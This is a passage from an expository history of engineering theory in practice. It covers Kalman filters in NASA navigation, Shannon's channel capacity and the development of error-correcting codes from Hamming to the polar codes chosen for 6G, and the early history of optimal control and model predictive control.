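NASA relied mainly on radio tracking from Earth during the voyage, with the onboard sightings as a backup. About nine months before Apollo 11 launched, the ground program for tracking the lunar module was not working. NASA turned to William Lear, an engineer at the contractor TRW, who wrote a Kalman filter with 21 state variables to process data from four Doppler radar stations. Flight controllers were to use its estimates to adjust the onboard ones, and a large disagreement would have forced them to abort the mission. Lear recalled that the final check of his program took place the day before lift-off.

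Apollo crews used the onboard filter from late 1968, almost nine years after Kalman's paper. The unmanned Ranger and Mariner probes of the 1960s also used Kalman filtering. The last Ranger flew in 1965, so if regular use began with those probes, the lag was at most about five years. Use on aircraft had to wait for suitable computers. Hampton, of a US Navy weapons laboratory, wrote that without powerful airborne digital computers the filter would have been only of academic interest in aerospace. McGee and Schmidt date the first flight test of a square-root filter on an airborne computer to 1972, with rapid growth after that.

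### What practice added

*Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) sets out what NASA's navigators have learned since. Much of the handbook deals with cases where the filter's computed uncertainty is too small.

The most instructive remedy is underweighting, which makes the filter respond less to a reading than Kalman's formula prescribes. It is useful when, for example, a spacecraft is 60,000 km from Earth's centre but its filter estimates 50,000 km, with an uncertainty of 10,000 km. The crew then measures Earth's apparent size with an instrument accurate to 20 seconds of arc. If the craft's motion is ignored, the standard filter divides the difference between the measured and predicted sizes by the rate at which apparent size changes with distance at 50,000 km. That rate is too steep for the true distance, so the estimate moves only to about 58,320 km. The remaining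 error is 1,680 km, but the filter's calculated uncertainty is now 38 km. Because that uncertainty is too small, a second sighting removes only about a third of the error, leaving some 1,100 km.

An underweighted filter multiplies the term *HPH*<sup>T</sup> in the gain formula by 1.2. This makes the first correction smaller, so the estimate reaches only about 56,940 km and is less accurate than the standard filter's. But the reported uncertainty, from the covariance formula that holds for any gain, is about 1,670 km, so the true error of 3,060 km is within two standard deviations. The second sighting then has much more effect and reduces the error to about 640 km, which is less than the standard filter's error after two sightings.

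The handbook advises against getting the same effect by exaggerating the measurement noise *R*, unless nothing else is feasible. In this example, even doubling *R* would hardly change the gain, because the prior uncertainty of 10,000 km is so much larger than the instrument's.

NASA's navigators also add bias states, as Smith and colleagues had suggested. From experience, the navigators prefer to model a bias as fading over time while small random disturbances renew it. If the filter treats a bias as constant, its estimated uncertainty about the bias eventually shrinks to almost nothing, and it cannot follow a later change. If it lets the bias wander without limit, the variance can grow during a long gap between readings until it is too large for the computer to store.

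Filters that factorize the covariance still use Potter's idea. The handbook has a chapter on a version that writes *P* as *UDU*<sup>T</sup>, where *D* is a diagonal matrix and *U* has ones on its diagonal and zeros below it. This version protects against the same rounding errors without calculating square roots.

The filter uses the residual to reject bad data, which the handbook calls editing. Before the first reading, the buoy filter's residual has a predicted variance of 4 + 1 = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres. The mistaken reading of 203 metres is 46 standard deviations from the predicted value, so a simple threshold would exclude it. But a filter whose computed variance has become too small will reject good readings because they differ from its bad estimate. The handbook therefore recommends letting operators override the test.

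Restarts help for the same reason. An operator should be able to enlarge the covariance without changing the estimate, so that the filter gives weight to new readings again. The spacecraft should also carry a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered since the start. If a run of bad readings ruins the estimate, the filter can restart from the backup without waiting for new values from Earth.

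In a foreword to the handbook, Robert Bishop, dean of engineering at Texas A&M University, calls the extended Kalman filter an ad hoc algorithm and says tuning it is largely an art. According to the editors' preface, such filters have been used on dozens of missions in the Gemini and Apollo era, more than a hundred Space Shuttle flights and numerous robotic missions, and no failure has ever been attributed to one of them.

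Both descriptions can be true. The Ames group kept the form of Kalman's equations but gave up the theorem's guarantee, and engineers compensated with simulation, safeguards and judgement. The record is NASA's own and depends on how investigators assigned blame. Many of these flights also had ground tracking to catch a bad estimate. The record is good evidence for the filter as NASA's experts use it, but much weaker evidence for the equations alone. Bishop himself warns that many engineers who use Kalman filters do not fully understand their assumptions, and that some of the methods Apollo and Shuttle navigators used to analyse their filters seem to have been lost.

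### The exact theory that engineers rarely used

A theory of filtering for nonlinear systems did exist. Stratonovich was already studying nonlinear problems when he derived Kalman's equations as a special case, and mathematicians developed the theory through the 1960s. An exact nonlinear filter keeps the whole probability distribution over possible states. Between readings, it moves every possible state forward according to the model. When a reading arrives, it multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state would have produced that reading, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

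For a linear system with Gaussian noise, the distribution stays Gaussian, so its mean and covariance describe it completely and the procedure reduces to the Kalman filter. A spacecraft's state has three numbers for position and three for velocity, so the filter stores 27 numbers, six for the estimate and 21 for the symmetric covariance matrix. In a nonlinear system, the distribution can bend or split into separate peaks, and usually no short list of numbers describes it. Approximating it on a grid with 100 values for each of the six state variables would require the computer to update a trillion points.

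Kalman warned in 1960 that calculating the optimal estimate explicitly is impossible in general. Mark Davis, a control theorist at Imperial College London, said in the 1990s that engineers had hardly used the exact theory because it was too complicated. In this case, ease of computation mattered more than a proof. Engineers adopted the extended filter, which had no proof of optimality but fitted the available computers, although the exact filter had a stronger guarantee and a wider scope.

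Bucy complained that people applied the extended filter to strongly nonlinear problems, ran into trouble and then tried all sorts of fixes. Faster computers have since made better approximations practical. Particle filters represent the distribution with many sample states, and sigma-point filters pass a few carefully chosen states through the full nonlinear equations. NASA's handbook covers the extended filter in its first chapter and sigma-point filters in its last.

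## Shannon's information theory and error-correcting codes

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved how fast a noisy channel can carry data with almost no errors, but his proof relied on a receiver that nobody could build. For 45 years, communication engineers faced a difficulty similar to the one in nonlinear filtering, where engineers settled for an approximate filter because the exact one took too much computing. Unlike Kalman, Shannon did not supply a procedure, so other people had to find ones that came close to his limit.

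### Bell Labs in 1948

Shannon, a mathematician and engineer, joined Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, in 1941. According to *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987), Shannon worked on cryptography there, and one of his theorems lay behind the speech scrambler Churchill used to talk to Roosevelt. In an interview with Price (1984), Shannon said that his starting point for information theory was a paper by Ralph Hartley. He thought it was a good paper, but it did not account for noise, probability or the best way to encode a message. Shannon chose this problem himself, unlike Wald, who was given his by the Navy.

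*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treats a message as a choice from a set of possible messages and ignores what it means. Shannon measured the uncertainty of such a choice by its entropy:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of outcome *x*, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, because its tosses are mostly predictable. A good code could record 1,000 tosses of this coin in about 469 binary digits on average.

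Mutual information measures how much the received signal *Y* reduces the uncertainty about the transmitted signal *X*:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about *X* that remains after the receiver sees *Y*. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information the sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each input.

### A channel that flips one bit in ten

Suppose a channel carries zeros and ones and flips each independently with probability 0.1. If the sender uses both symbols equally often, *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. When the receiver sees a 1, the probability that the sender sent a 1 is 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits, the same as for a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, so the capacity is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per use.

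Errors in a tenth of the bits reduce a channel's capacity by nearly half. *Approaching the Shannon Limit* (McEliece, 2005) compares this channel with one that erases a tenth of the bits, leaving visible gaps, and has a capacity of 0.9. Hidden errors reduce capacity more because the receiver also has to work out where they are.

The obvious defence against noise is to send each bit several times and have the receiver take a majority vote. If the channel flips each bit independently with probability 0.1, a vote over three copies gives the wrong bit when two or three of them are flipped, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

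| Copies of each bit | Message bits per 1,000 uses | Chance that a message bit is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 percent |
| 3 | 333 | 2.8 percent |
| 5 | 200 | 0.9 percent |
| 23 | 43 | 1 in 2 million |

Shannon's channel coding theorem shows that a sender can have almost no errors without accepting a rate close to zero, contrary to what this table suggests. For any rate below capacity, such as 530 message bits per 1,000 channel uses, there are codes with as few errors as anyone wants. Above capacity, no code can bring the error rate close to zero.

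### A proof without a design

Shannon analysed random codes instead of designing a particular one. Suppose the sender wants to send 5,000 message bits in 10,000 uses of the channel. For every possible message, someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and writes down the result as that message's codeword. The sender and the receiver both have a copy of this codebook.

The channel will flip about 1,000 of the 10,000 bits, and only about once in 700 transmissions will it flip more than 1,090. The receiver therefore looks for a codeword that differs from the received sequence in at most 1,090 places. The right codeword nearly always qualifies. A wrong one is just another 10,000 coin tosses, and it qualifies only by luck. About 2<sup>4,969</sup> sequences at most lie that close to the received one, out of 2<sup>10,000</sup>. With 2<sup>5,000</sup> codewords in the book, the chance that any wrong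 one qualifies is at most about

$$2^{5000} \times \frac{2^{4969}}{2^{10000}} = 2^{-31}$$

or less than one in two billion. For longer blocks, the share of flipped bits stays closer to 10 percent, so the receiver can use a tighter threshold. The exponent 4,969 then falls towards 0.469 per transmitted bit. False matches become ever rarer as long as the rate is below 1 − 0.469, which is the capacity.

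These figures are averages over all random codebooks. At least one codebook must do as well as the average, so a good code exists. But the codebook in the example has 2<sup>5,000</sup> entries, a number with 1,506 digits, and the receiver has to search it for a match. MIT News notes that even for 1,000-bit messages, the codebook wouldn't fit on all the hard drives in the world.

In 1955 the information theorist Peter Elias dealt with the sender's half of the problem by showing that random linear codes do as well on average as completely random ones. In a linear code, each transmitted bit records whether the sum of certain message bits is odd or even, so the sender in the example needs only a table of 50 million zeros and ones, about 6 megabytes. The receiver still has to find the closest codeword among 2<sup>5,000</sup>, so the search for good codes became largely a search for codes that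 were practical to decode.

### Fame before use

Information theory became fashionable well before it became useful. In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, Shannon's colleague Pierce (1973) judged most papers published on the subject up to 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work. By 1956 its vocabulary had spread to psychology and economics, and Shannon wrote a short editorial, *The Bandwagon*, to cool the enthusiasm. Noll's *Claude E. Shannon* quotes the editorial's conclusion that the subject had been "sold, if not oversold". Shannon thought the theory's reputation had perhaps outgrown its accomplishments, and that the theory was not necessarily relevant to the social sciences.

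Shannon was open to crossing fields (he had published a paper on computer chess in 1950) and expected some of his concepts to prove useful elsewhere, but he wanted people to establish this by experiment, not by translating words into a new domain. The coding theorem supports his caution because it guarantees reliable communication at rates below capacity for a designer who knows the noise statistics and can choose a long code for both ends. Two people in conversation have not agreed on such a code, so even if a researcher calculates the mutual information between them, the theorem guarantees nothing about how well they communicate. Later writers have nevertheless applied mutual information to many other subjects, including arguments about AI.

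Communication engineers initially got little practical use from the theory. Forney worked at Codex, a company that built decoders. In *Coding and its application in space communications* (1970), he called the history of coding theory probably unique in engineering because "the ultimate theorems came first" and the practical applications later. He recalled that for years, talks on progress in information theory at engineering conventions tended to confirm practical engineers' belief that the theory would do nothing for them.

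Forney gave two reasons for the delay. The first was that the theorems showed that nearly all codes are good but did not provide a usable one. The second was that most of the theorems assume that noise affects each symbol independently, as in the one-in-ten channel, but errors on everyday channels such as telephone lines, cables and short-wave radio came in bursts. Forney repeats a description of one very good channel whose errors came mainly from a noisy Coke machine near the receiver.

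### Why deep space was the first good customer

A signal from a distant spacecraft suffers from almost nothing except noise in the receiver's own front end. Tests found that this noise was Gaussian and independent from moment to moment, exactly as the theory assumed. Engineers could therefore apply the theorems directly and predict performance to a fraction of a decibel. For such a channel, Shannon's capacity in bits per second is

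$$C = W \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$$

where *W* is the bandwidth in hertz and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power.

A power ratio of *a* equals 10 log<sub>10</sub> *a* decibels (dB), so 10 dB is a factor of 10, 3 dB is about a factor of 2, and 1 dB is an increase of about 26 percent. Engineers compare codes using the ratio of the energy per message bit to the noise power per hertz. The capacity formula implies that no system can work reliably with a ratio below 0.69, or −1.6 dB, even with unlimited bandwidth. Without coding, a system needs 9.6 dB to limit errors to one bit in 100,000. An ideal code could therefore reduce the required ratio by up to 11.2 dB, a factor of 13.

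A spacecraft that needs more signal power must carry a larger transmitter or antenna, or else send its pictures more slowly. Forney wrote in 1970 that a decibel in this business often cost millions of dollars. Costello and Forney (2006) add in *Channel Coding* that bandwidth was plentiful, so sending the extra bits was little burden, and that the decoder could be almost as complex as its designers liked because it stayed on Earth. The spacecraft needed only an encoder, which could be as simple as a shift register (a row of memory cells whose contents move along one place at each tick) with a few adders.

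Pioneer 9 took the first code into space in 1968. By 1970, according to Forney, every space system he knew of from the previous two years or so had coding in its design. Shannon's theorem therefore took about 20 years to reach regular use, or perhaps 15 counting the hundreds of decoders for bursty channels that Codex built during the 1960s. Codex's decoder business never grew very large.

### Uses of the limit before any code came near it

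The limit was first used to show that coding was worth the money. Forney put the potential saving at 8 to 11 dB, depending on how many errors the user could tolerate, and no existing code came close to that.

Designers could also use capacity to estimate how a part of a receiver would affect performance before building it. A simple receiver makes a "hard" decision: it turns each noisy voltage into a 0 or a 1 and discards how far the voltage was from the threshold. By calculating the capacity with and without that step, engineers found that hard decisions require about 2 dB more signal power. Receivers for space communication therefore often kept eight voltage levels instead of two, which gave the decoder "soft" decisions. A similar calculation shows that sending four coded bits for every message bit brings the minimum energy per message bit within 0.8 dB of its value for unlimited bandwidth,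 so adding more redundancy gains little.

Engineers could also draw the wrong conclusion from the limit. In 1970 Forney argued that coding would offer much less on telephone lines, which had strong signals and narrow bandwidth, because ordinary signalling with many voltage levels achieves a growing share of the capacity in bits per second as power rises. But the gap measured in power does not close. Costello and Forney later put it at about 8.5 dB for uncoded transmission. For a modem that sends 2,400 symbols a second, closing that gap would add about 6,800 bits per second, a large gain when modems ran at 9,600.

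Gottfried Ungerboeck found a way to achieve part of this gain in the 1970s but didn't publish it until 1982. A telephone line has no spare bandwidth for extra bits, so he enlarged the set of signals instead, for example from 16 to 32. His capacity calculations showed that doubling the set was enough. He gained 3 to 4 dB with simple codes of four to eight states. The international modem standard of 1986 included a code of this type.

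### Algebraic codes and why they stopped short

Richard Hamming, a colleague of Shannon's, devised the first substantial error-correcting code, and Shannon mentioned it in the 1948 paper. The code adds three parity bits to four message bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first parity bit records whether *a* + *b* + *d* is odd, the second does the same for *a* + *c* + *d*, and the third for *b* + *c* + *d*. If the channel flips one of the seven bits, the receiver can identify it from which parity checks fail. For example, if only the first two checks fail, then *a* is wrong, and if only the third fails, the third parity bit is wrong. A few logic circuits can decode it.

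On the channel that flips one bit in ten, 15 percent of the blocks contain two or more errors, and the decoder gets those blocks wrong. A better code of the same rate could not make decoding errors arbitrarily rare, because Hamming's code sends 4 message bits in 7 uses, or 0.571 per use, which is more than the channel's capacity of 0.531.

Mathematicians then looked for codes that correct more errors. Marcel Golay found one that corrects any three errors in 23 bits, and around 1960 several researchers used the algebra of finite number systems to construct large families of codes. The most successful are Reed–Solomon codes, which treat a group of bits, often eight, as a single symbol. In one widely used version, a block has 223 message symbols and 32 check symbols, and the decoder can correct up to 16 wrong symbols. A scratch on a compact disc may ruin eight neighbouring bits, but those bits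 belong to only one or two symbols. Compact discs have used Reed–Solomon codes since the 1980 standard, and Costello and Forney think these codes are probably the most widely deployed of all.

These codes were still far from the limit. Costello and Forney attribute this partly to algebraists' focus on maximizing the minimum distance, the number of places in which the two most similar codewords differ. A code with a minimum distance of 7 is guaranteed to correct any three errors, but Shannon's proof requires only that typical error patterns be corrected. For that, a code should resemble a random one, with few pairs of codewords unusually close together. The standard algebraic decoders also worked from hard decisions, which lost 2 dB or more before decoding began. And the early codes were very short, while Shannon's theorem depends on long blocks.

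At a 1971 workshop in Florida, later known as the "coding is dead" workshop, Ned Weldon said that coding theorists were a small, inbred group who had lost touch with reality. Irwin Jacobs, a founder of the decoder company Linkabit, held up an integrated circuit and said that it was the future of coding. Costello and Forney conclude that both men were right. The algebraic approach had reached diminishing returns, and over the next 35 years electronics became about a million times faster.

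### Convolutional codes and the Voyager system

Elias introduced convolutional codes in 1955. In these codes, message bits enter a shift register one at a time. After each step, the encoder typically transmits two bits calculated from the register's contents, so each message bit affects several pairs of transmitted bits.

Pioneer 9 used a code of this kind with sequential decoding, which Jack Wozencraft had invented in about 1957. The decoder guesses the message bit by bit, continues as long as the guesses fit the received signal, and backs up to try others when they stop fitting. A minicomputer with a 1 MHz clock could decode Pioneer's 512 bits per second in real time. At the mission's target of about one wrong bit in 200, the code gained 3.3 dB, enough to double the data rate. But sequential decoding can take millions of guesses to get through a noisy stretch of signal.

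The Mariner spacecraft of 1969 used a simpler block code with 64 codewords, each 32 bits long. A special-purpose computer on the ground compared the received signal with all 64. This is the exhaustive search from Shannon's proof, and it was feasible because there were so few codewords.

In 1967 Andrew Viterbi described a decoder for convolutional codes as a step in a proof about error rates. Suppose the encoder's register holds six earlier bits, and so has 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible states. For each state, the decoder stores only the most likely message that leads there. The next message bit can be 0 or 1, which gives 128 candidates, two for each new state, and the decoder drops the less likely of each pair. The work per bit doesn't depend on the message's length, and the result is still the most likely message of all. Jerry Heller of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory noticed that codes short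 enough for this method could gain about 6 dB. Linkabit's first 64-state decoder filled a rack and handled 2 million bits per second. By about 1975 the company had put the algorithm on a chip.

In 1966 Forney proposed concatenated codes, in which the sender applies an outer code and then an inner one, and the receiver decodes them in reverse order. Voyager, launched in 1977, used a Reed–Solomon outer code with a 64-state convolutional inner code. When the Viterbi decoder for the inner code fails, its errors come in bursts, which a Reed–Solomon decoder handles well. The Reed–Solomon part needed purpose-built hardware, which ran at up to about a million bits per second. The combination became a NASA standard.

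Forney also proved that concatenated codes can work at any rate below capacity, with decoding effort that grows as a power of the block length instead of exponentially. Shannon's problem therefore had an efficient solution in theory by 1966. But the theorem describes what happens as blocks grow ever longer, and does not give the block length needed to get within 1 dB of the limit. The codes that were practical to build remained well short of that limit.

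Better decoders on Earth could make up for broken equipment in space. When the main antenna of the Jupiter probe Galileo failed to open, engineers reprogrammed the spacecraft around 1992 with a stronger concatenated code. Its inner code had 16,384 states instead of the usual 64, and NASA had a machine called the Big Viterbi Decoder to handle them. The new scheme gained about 10.2 dB over uncoded transmission.

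### Turbo codes and Gallager's codes

The breakthrough came from outside coding theory. Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design in France, was studying a soft-decision decoder that his colleague Alain Glavieux had suggested putting on a chip. He had read that such a decoder amplifies the signal-to-noise ratio, and he wondered whether feeding its output back in would raise the ratio further.

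Their turbo code, named after the turbocharger, sends the message with two sets of parity bits. One simple 16-state encoder calculates the first set from the message, and an identical encoder calculates the second from the same message bits in scrambled order. At the receiver, the first decoder estimates the probability that each message bit is a 1, but passes on only the evidence from its own parity bits. The second decoder uses that evidence to improve the estimates and passes its own new evidence back. If the decoders passed on everything, they would soon count the same evidence twice. Forney, quoted by MIT News, compares this to hearing the same rumour repeatedly from the same people and starting to believe it.

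Berrou, Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva in 1993 and reported performance within 1 dB of the Shannon limit. Many in the audience assumed that they had made a 3 dB error. They had arrived at the design largely by trial and error and could not fully explain why it worked. Laboratories confirmed the result within a year. The code took about as much work to decode as NASA's concatenated code but needed about 1.6 dB less signal power. One flaw of turbo codes is that some codewords are very similar, so once the error rate is very low, extra power reduces it only slightly.

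Researchers trying to explain turbo codes soon found an equally good design that was more than 30 years old. Robert Gallager, a student of Elias, had described low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT. They use parity checks like Hamming's, but the blocks are long and each check covers only a few bits. The decoder alternates between bits and checks, revising the probability of each bit. Gallager suspected that his codes might be very good but couldn't confirm it. McEliece points out that Gallager lacked the computers to simulate them, and the decoder was too complex for the electronics of the 1960s. Costello and Forney find it harder to explain why coding theorists ignored the codes until the mid-1990s, when David MacKay and Daniel Spielman independently rediscovered them.

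Theorists then worked out how well these decoders perform. McEliece gives a simple case, a channel that erases a fraction *p* of the bits. Suppose every bit belongs to three checks and every check covers six bits. A check can restore a missing bit only if the other five are known. If each of those is missing with probability *x*, the check fails with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>5</sup>. When a bit reports to one of its checks, it is still missing only if the channel erased it and both its other checks failed:

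$$x_{\text{next}} = p\left(1 - (1-x)^5\right)^2$$

Starting from *x* = *p*, repeated rounds reduce *x* to zero if *p* is below 0.429. Above that value, the decoder gets stuck. The channel's capacity at the threshold is 0.571, and the code's rate is 0.5, so this simple design achieves 87.6 percent of capacity when the blocks are long. Designers used the same kind of analysis to get much closer to capacity by letting some bits take part in many more checks than others.

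The table below gives the gap between each code and the Shannon limit for its own rate, calculated from the performance figures in Costello and Forney. The permitted error rate is one bit in 100,000, except for the LDPC code, where it is about one in a million.

| Code | Gap to the limit | Power needed, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 dB | 6.0 |
| Hamming code, 31 bits | 7.5 dB | 5.6 |
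| Golay code, 23 bits | 7.2 dB | 5.2 |
| Mariner block code | 6.8 dB | 4.8 |
| 64-state convolutional code, Viterbi decoder | about 4 dB | about 2.5 |
| Voyager concatenated code | 2.5 dB | 1.8 |
| Turbo code of 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 |
| LDPC code, blocks of 10 million bits | 0.04 dB | 1.01 |

The Hamming code saves some power, but it hardly narrows the gap to the limit because it also lowers the data rate, and the limit is lower at lower rates. The LDPC result comes from a computer simulation with blocks far too long for a telephone call.

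### Polar codes and the choices for 5G and 6G

Third-generation mobile phones began using turbo codes in the early 2000s, but the evidence for the codes' performance was experimental. Arıkan (2008), in *Channel polarization*, constructed codes and proved that they reach capacity on a broad class of binary-input channels, including the one that flips one bit in ten.

The idea is easiest to see on a channel that erases half of the bits. To send two message bits, *u* and *v*, the sender transmits *u* + *v* modulo 2 and then *v*. The receiver needs both transmissions to work out *u*, so *u* is lost with probability 0.75. Given *u*, the receiver can work out *v* from either transmission, so *v* is lost with probability only 0.25. This turns two equal channels into a worse one and a better one. As the sender repeats this step on longer and longer blocks, nearly all the resulting channels approach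 being either perfect or useless. The sender puts data on the good ones and fixed, known bits on the rest.

For the one-in-ten channel, the share of good ones approaches the capacity, 53.1 percent. The gap to the limit therefore shrinks toward 0 dB as the blocks grow, though it stays above 0 dB at any practical length. Encoding and decoding a block of *N* bits takes work that grows only as *N* log *N*, which an ordinary chip can handle.

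Phones on 5G networks use LDPC codes for data and polar codes for control messages, the short instructions that keep phone and network coordinated. *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025), a document from the standards body 3GPP, records that 3GPP took both as the baseline for 6G ("AI" means agenda item). RCR Wireless News (2026) reports that meetings in August and October 2025 settled the main foundations of the 6G radio signal, on the principle of keeping proven 5G technology. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* reports that by June 2026 3GPP had agreed to reuse the 5G codes largely as they are, with some enhancements.

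The Shannon limit helps explain this restraint. Samsung Research's *Physical Layer Innovations Driving 6G Evolution* observes that the 5G codes already bring links close to the limit, so further gains of the same kind look marginal. Engineers have turned to speed and cost instead. AccelerComm's *LDPC decoder throughput and chip area* (2025) quotes a working assumption from October 2025 that the peak data rate for 6G should be twice the 5G target, with acceptable complexity in both phones and networks.

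3GPP's *Session Notes of AI 10.3.1* (2026), from a February meeting in Gothenburg, show that delegates were still considering whether to keep the largest LDPC block at 8,448 bits for 6G or double it. They agreed to compare proposals by the computing needed to match the 5G code's error rate, and by the signal power needed for the same amount of computing. They also encouraged companies to report each design's decoding speed relative to its chip area. For long control messages, their tests assumed a polar decoder that keeps 8 or 16 candidate messages and uses a checksum to choose between them, whereas Arıkan's original decoder decides each bit in turn and never revises it. Ericsson expects the first commercial 6G systems in 2030, seventy years after Gallager's thesis.

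## Optimal control in flight paths, chemical plants and rocket landing

An engineer who uses optimal control chooses an input over time, such as an aircraft's angle of climb, the fuel flow to a furnace or the thrust of a rocket, to minimize a stated quantity. The founders of optimal control wrote down equations whose solution is the best plan, whereas Shannon proved that good codes exist without showing how to build one. The equations were hard to solve, and aerospace engineers, refinery engineers and rocket designers dealt with this difficulty in different ways. How much credit the theory deserves differs in each case.

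A problem in optimal control consists of a model and a cost:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,u), \qquad J = \int_0^T L(x,u)\,dt$$

Here *x* is the state, *u* is the input, which must stay within given limits, *f* describes how the state changes, and *L* is the cost per second. Mathematicians since Lagrange had studied such problems under the name calculus of variations. *Optimal control*, an encyclopedia article, dates the two modern methods to the 1950s, when Lev Pontryagin and his co-workers in the Soviet Union developed the maximum principle and Richard Bellman in the United States developed dynamic programming.

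### The fastest move of a cart

Pontryagin's method attaches a price, λ, to each number in the state. The price is the rate at which the cost still to come would change if that number were slightly larger. The prices and the cost per second combine into a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

$$H = L(x,u) + \lambda^T f(x,u), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}$$

At every moment, the best plan uses the permitted input that minimizes *H*. Pontryagin wrote *H* with the opposite sign and maximized it, which is why the result is called the maximum principle.

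Suppose a cart has to move 100 metres along a track, from rest to rest, as quickly as possible, and can speed up or brake at no more than 1 m/s². Its state is its position *p* and velocity *v*, and the input *u* is its acceleration. The cost is 1 per second, so the total cost is the time taken, and the Hamiltonian is

$$H = 1 + \lambda_p v + \lambda_v u$$

Only the last term contains *u*, so *H* is smallest under full acceleration when λ<sub>v</sub> is negative and under full braking when it is positive. The second equation above makes λ<sub>p</sub> constant and λ<sub>v</sub> a straight line in time. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so the cart switches from acceleration to braking only once. Full acceleration for 10 seconds takes it 50 metres and brings it to 10 m/s. Full braking for another 10 seconds covers the other 50 metres.

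The costates are useful in themselves. In this problem λ<sub>p</sub> is −0.1, so a head start of one metre saves about a tenth of a second. The formula for the shortest time confirms this. Covering *d* metres takes 2√*d* seconds, which is 20 seconds for 100 metres and about 19.9 seconds for 99 metres.

### Bellman's table

Bellman's method starts from the end. Let *V*(*x*) be the lowest possible cost of finishing from state *x*. Whatever the first step is, the rest of the plan must be the best one from wherever that step leads, so

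$$V(x) = \min_u \left[\,\text{cost of this step} + V(\text{next state})\,\right]$$

For the cart, the table below compares three choices for the first second, each followed by the best possible driving.

| Acceleration in the first second | Position and speed afterwards | Shortest time from there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.5 m, 1 m/s | 19.0 s | 20.0 s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.25 m, 0.5 m/s | 19.5 s | 20.5 s |
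| 0 | 0 m, 0 m/s | 20.0 s | 21.0 s |

A computer that has stored *V* for every state can find the best input from any of them, even after a gust or a slippery rail puts the system in an unexpected state. The maximum principle gives conditions that the best path from one starting point must satisfy, but a path that isn't the best can satisfy them too.

But the table grows very quickly with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for position and 100 for velocity, the cart needs 10,000 cells. A spacecraft with six state variables needs 100<sup>6</sup>, or 10<sup>12</sup>, the same number that made exact nonlinear filtering impractical. That is about 77 million times the memory that NASA's 1962 lunar navigation simulation used. Bellman called this problem the curse of dimensionality.

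### Flight paths computed in advance

The maximum principle needs no table, but its equations can be hard to solve. Arthur Bryson met this difficulty in 1952 at Hughes, a missile maker, when an officer at a test range wanted to know how far an air-to-air missile could glide if its guidance failed after the motor burned out. The standard rule for gliders is to fly at the best ratio of lift to drag, which would have sent the missile into a loop. Bryson's colleague Richard Edwards expressed the question as a problem in the calculus of variations, with multipliers that play the same role as those in the maximum principle. The best analog computers of the day could not solve it.

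In such problems the engineer knows the state at the start, but some of the conditions apply only at the end. The engineer can guess the starting values of the costates, calculate the whole flight, see how far it misses and guess again. A small error in the guess can cause a large miss. If λ<sub>v</sub> for the cart starts at the correct −1 but rises 10 percent too fast, the cart brakes after 9.1 seconds and stops 17 metres short. In a long flight with many state variables, a slightly wrong guess can produce a path that doesn't help the engineer choose the next guess.

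In 1960 and 1961 Henry Kelley and Bryson's group independently developed a better approach, the gradient method. The computer starts with any plausible schedule of inputs and simulates the flight. It then works backwards from the end to calculate how a small change of input at each moment would affect the result. It adjusts the whole schedule slightly to improve the result, and repeats these steps until no adjustment helps.

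At Raytheon, another missile maker, Stanley Ross used a digital computer in 1957 to find how a ground-to-air missile should vary its thrust to fly as far as possible. Walter Denham then calculated the re-entry path that heats a lifting spacecraft least and, in 1961, the fastest climb for a supersonic interceptor. The climb problem is harder than it looks because an aircraft can convert speed into height. At 300 m/s, it has enough kinetic energy to coast up another 4.6 km, ignoring drag, so the fastest climb may involve first flying level, or even diving, to gain speed.

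In the summer of 1963, Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho taught a two-week course on these methods at Harvard to about 100 engineers, most of them from industry. Apollo's engineers were studying them too. *Apollo Guidance and Navigation Notes*, a 1963 collection by Holdsworth, Harte and colleagues, includes two notes on Pontryagin's theory, one on computing optimal controls, and others on the fastest rendezvous and the best path home after an aborted mission. If regular use began with such design studies, the lag was less than ten years. However, the maximum principle was only partly responsible for this progress. Edwards had posed his problem with older mathematics, and the main changes between 1952 and 1961 were the arrival of digital computers and an efficient algorithm.

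A schedule computed in advance depends on an accurate model. If the cart's motor delivers 0.9 m/s² instead of 1 and the cart still brakes at 10 seconds, it stops after 85.5 metres. The same theory also gives a rule based on measurements, under which the cart brakes when the distance left equals *v*²/2, the distance it needs to stop. With this rule, the cart with the weak motor stops on the mark, only half a second later than planned. For most systems nobody can write down such a rule, and the alternative is to keep replanning from new measurements.

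### Refineries and model predictive control

This is model predictive control, the method used to heat the house in Indiana. The idea was in print by 1963, and a 1967 textbook on optimal control described it clearly. But the engineers who made it work were in oil and chemical plants, where Kalman's theory of optimal feedback, known as LQG, had had little influence. Qin and Badgwell (2003) suggest in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* that the main reason for this may have been cultural, since plant engineers either hadn't encountered the theory or thought it impractical.

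The reasons were also technical. LQG did not deal with limits, and a plant usually earns most when it runs at several of them at once, such as a maximum temperature and a fully open valve. Suppose a reactor makes more product when hotter but must stay below 500 °C. If its temperature varies by 10 degrees either way, the operators have to aim for 490. A controller that holds it to within 3 degrees lets them aim for 497, and the extra output pays for the controller. Jacques Richalet and his colleagues in France made this argument in the 1970s. They reported annual savings of $150,000 on a refinery distillation column and $220,000 from two columns in a PVC plant.

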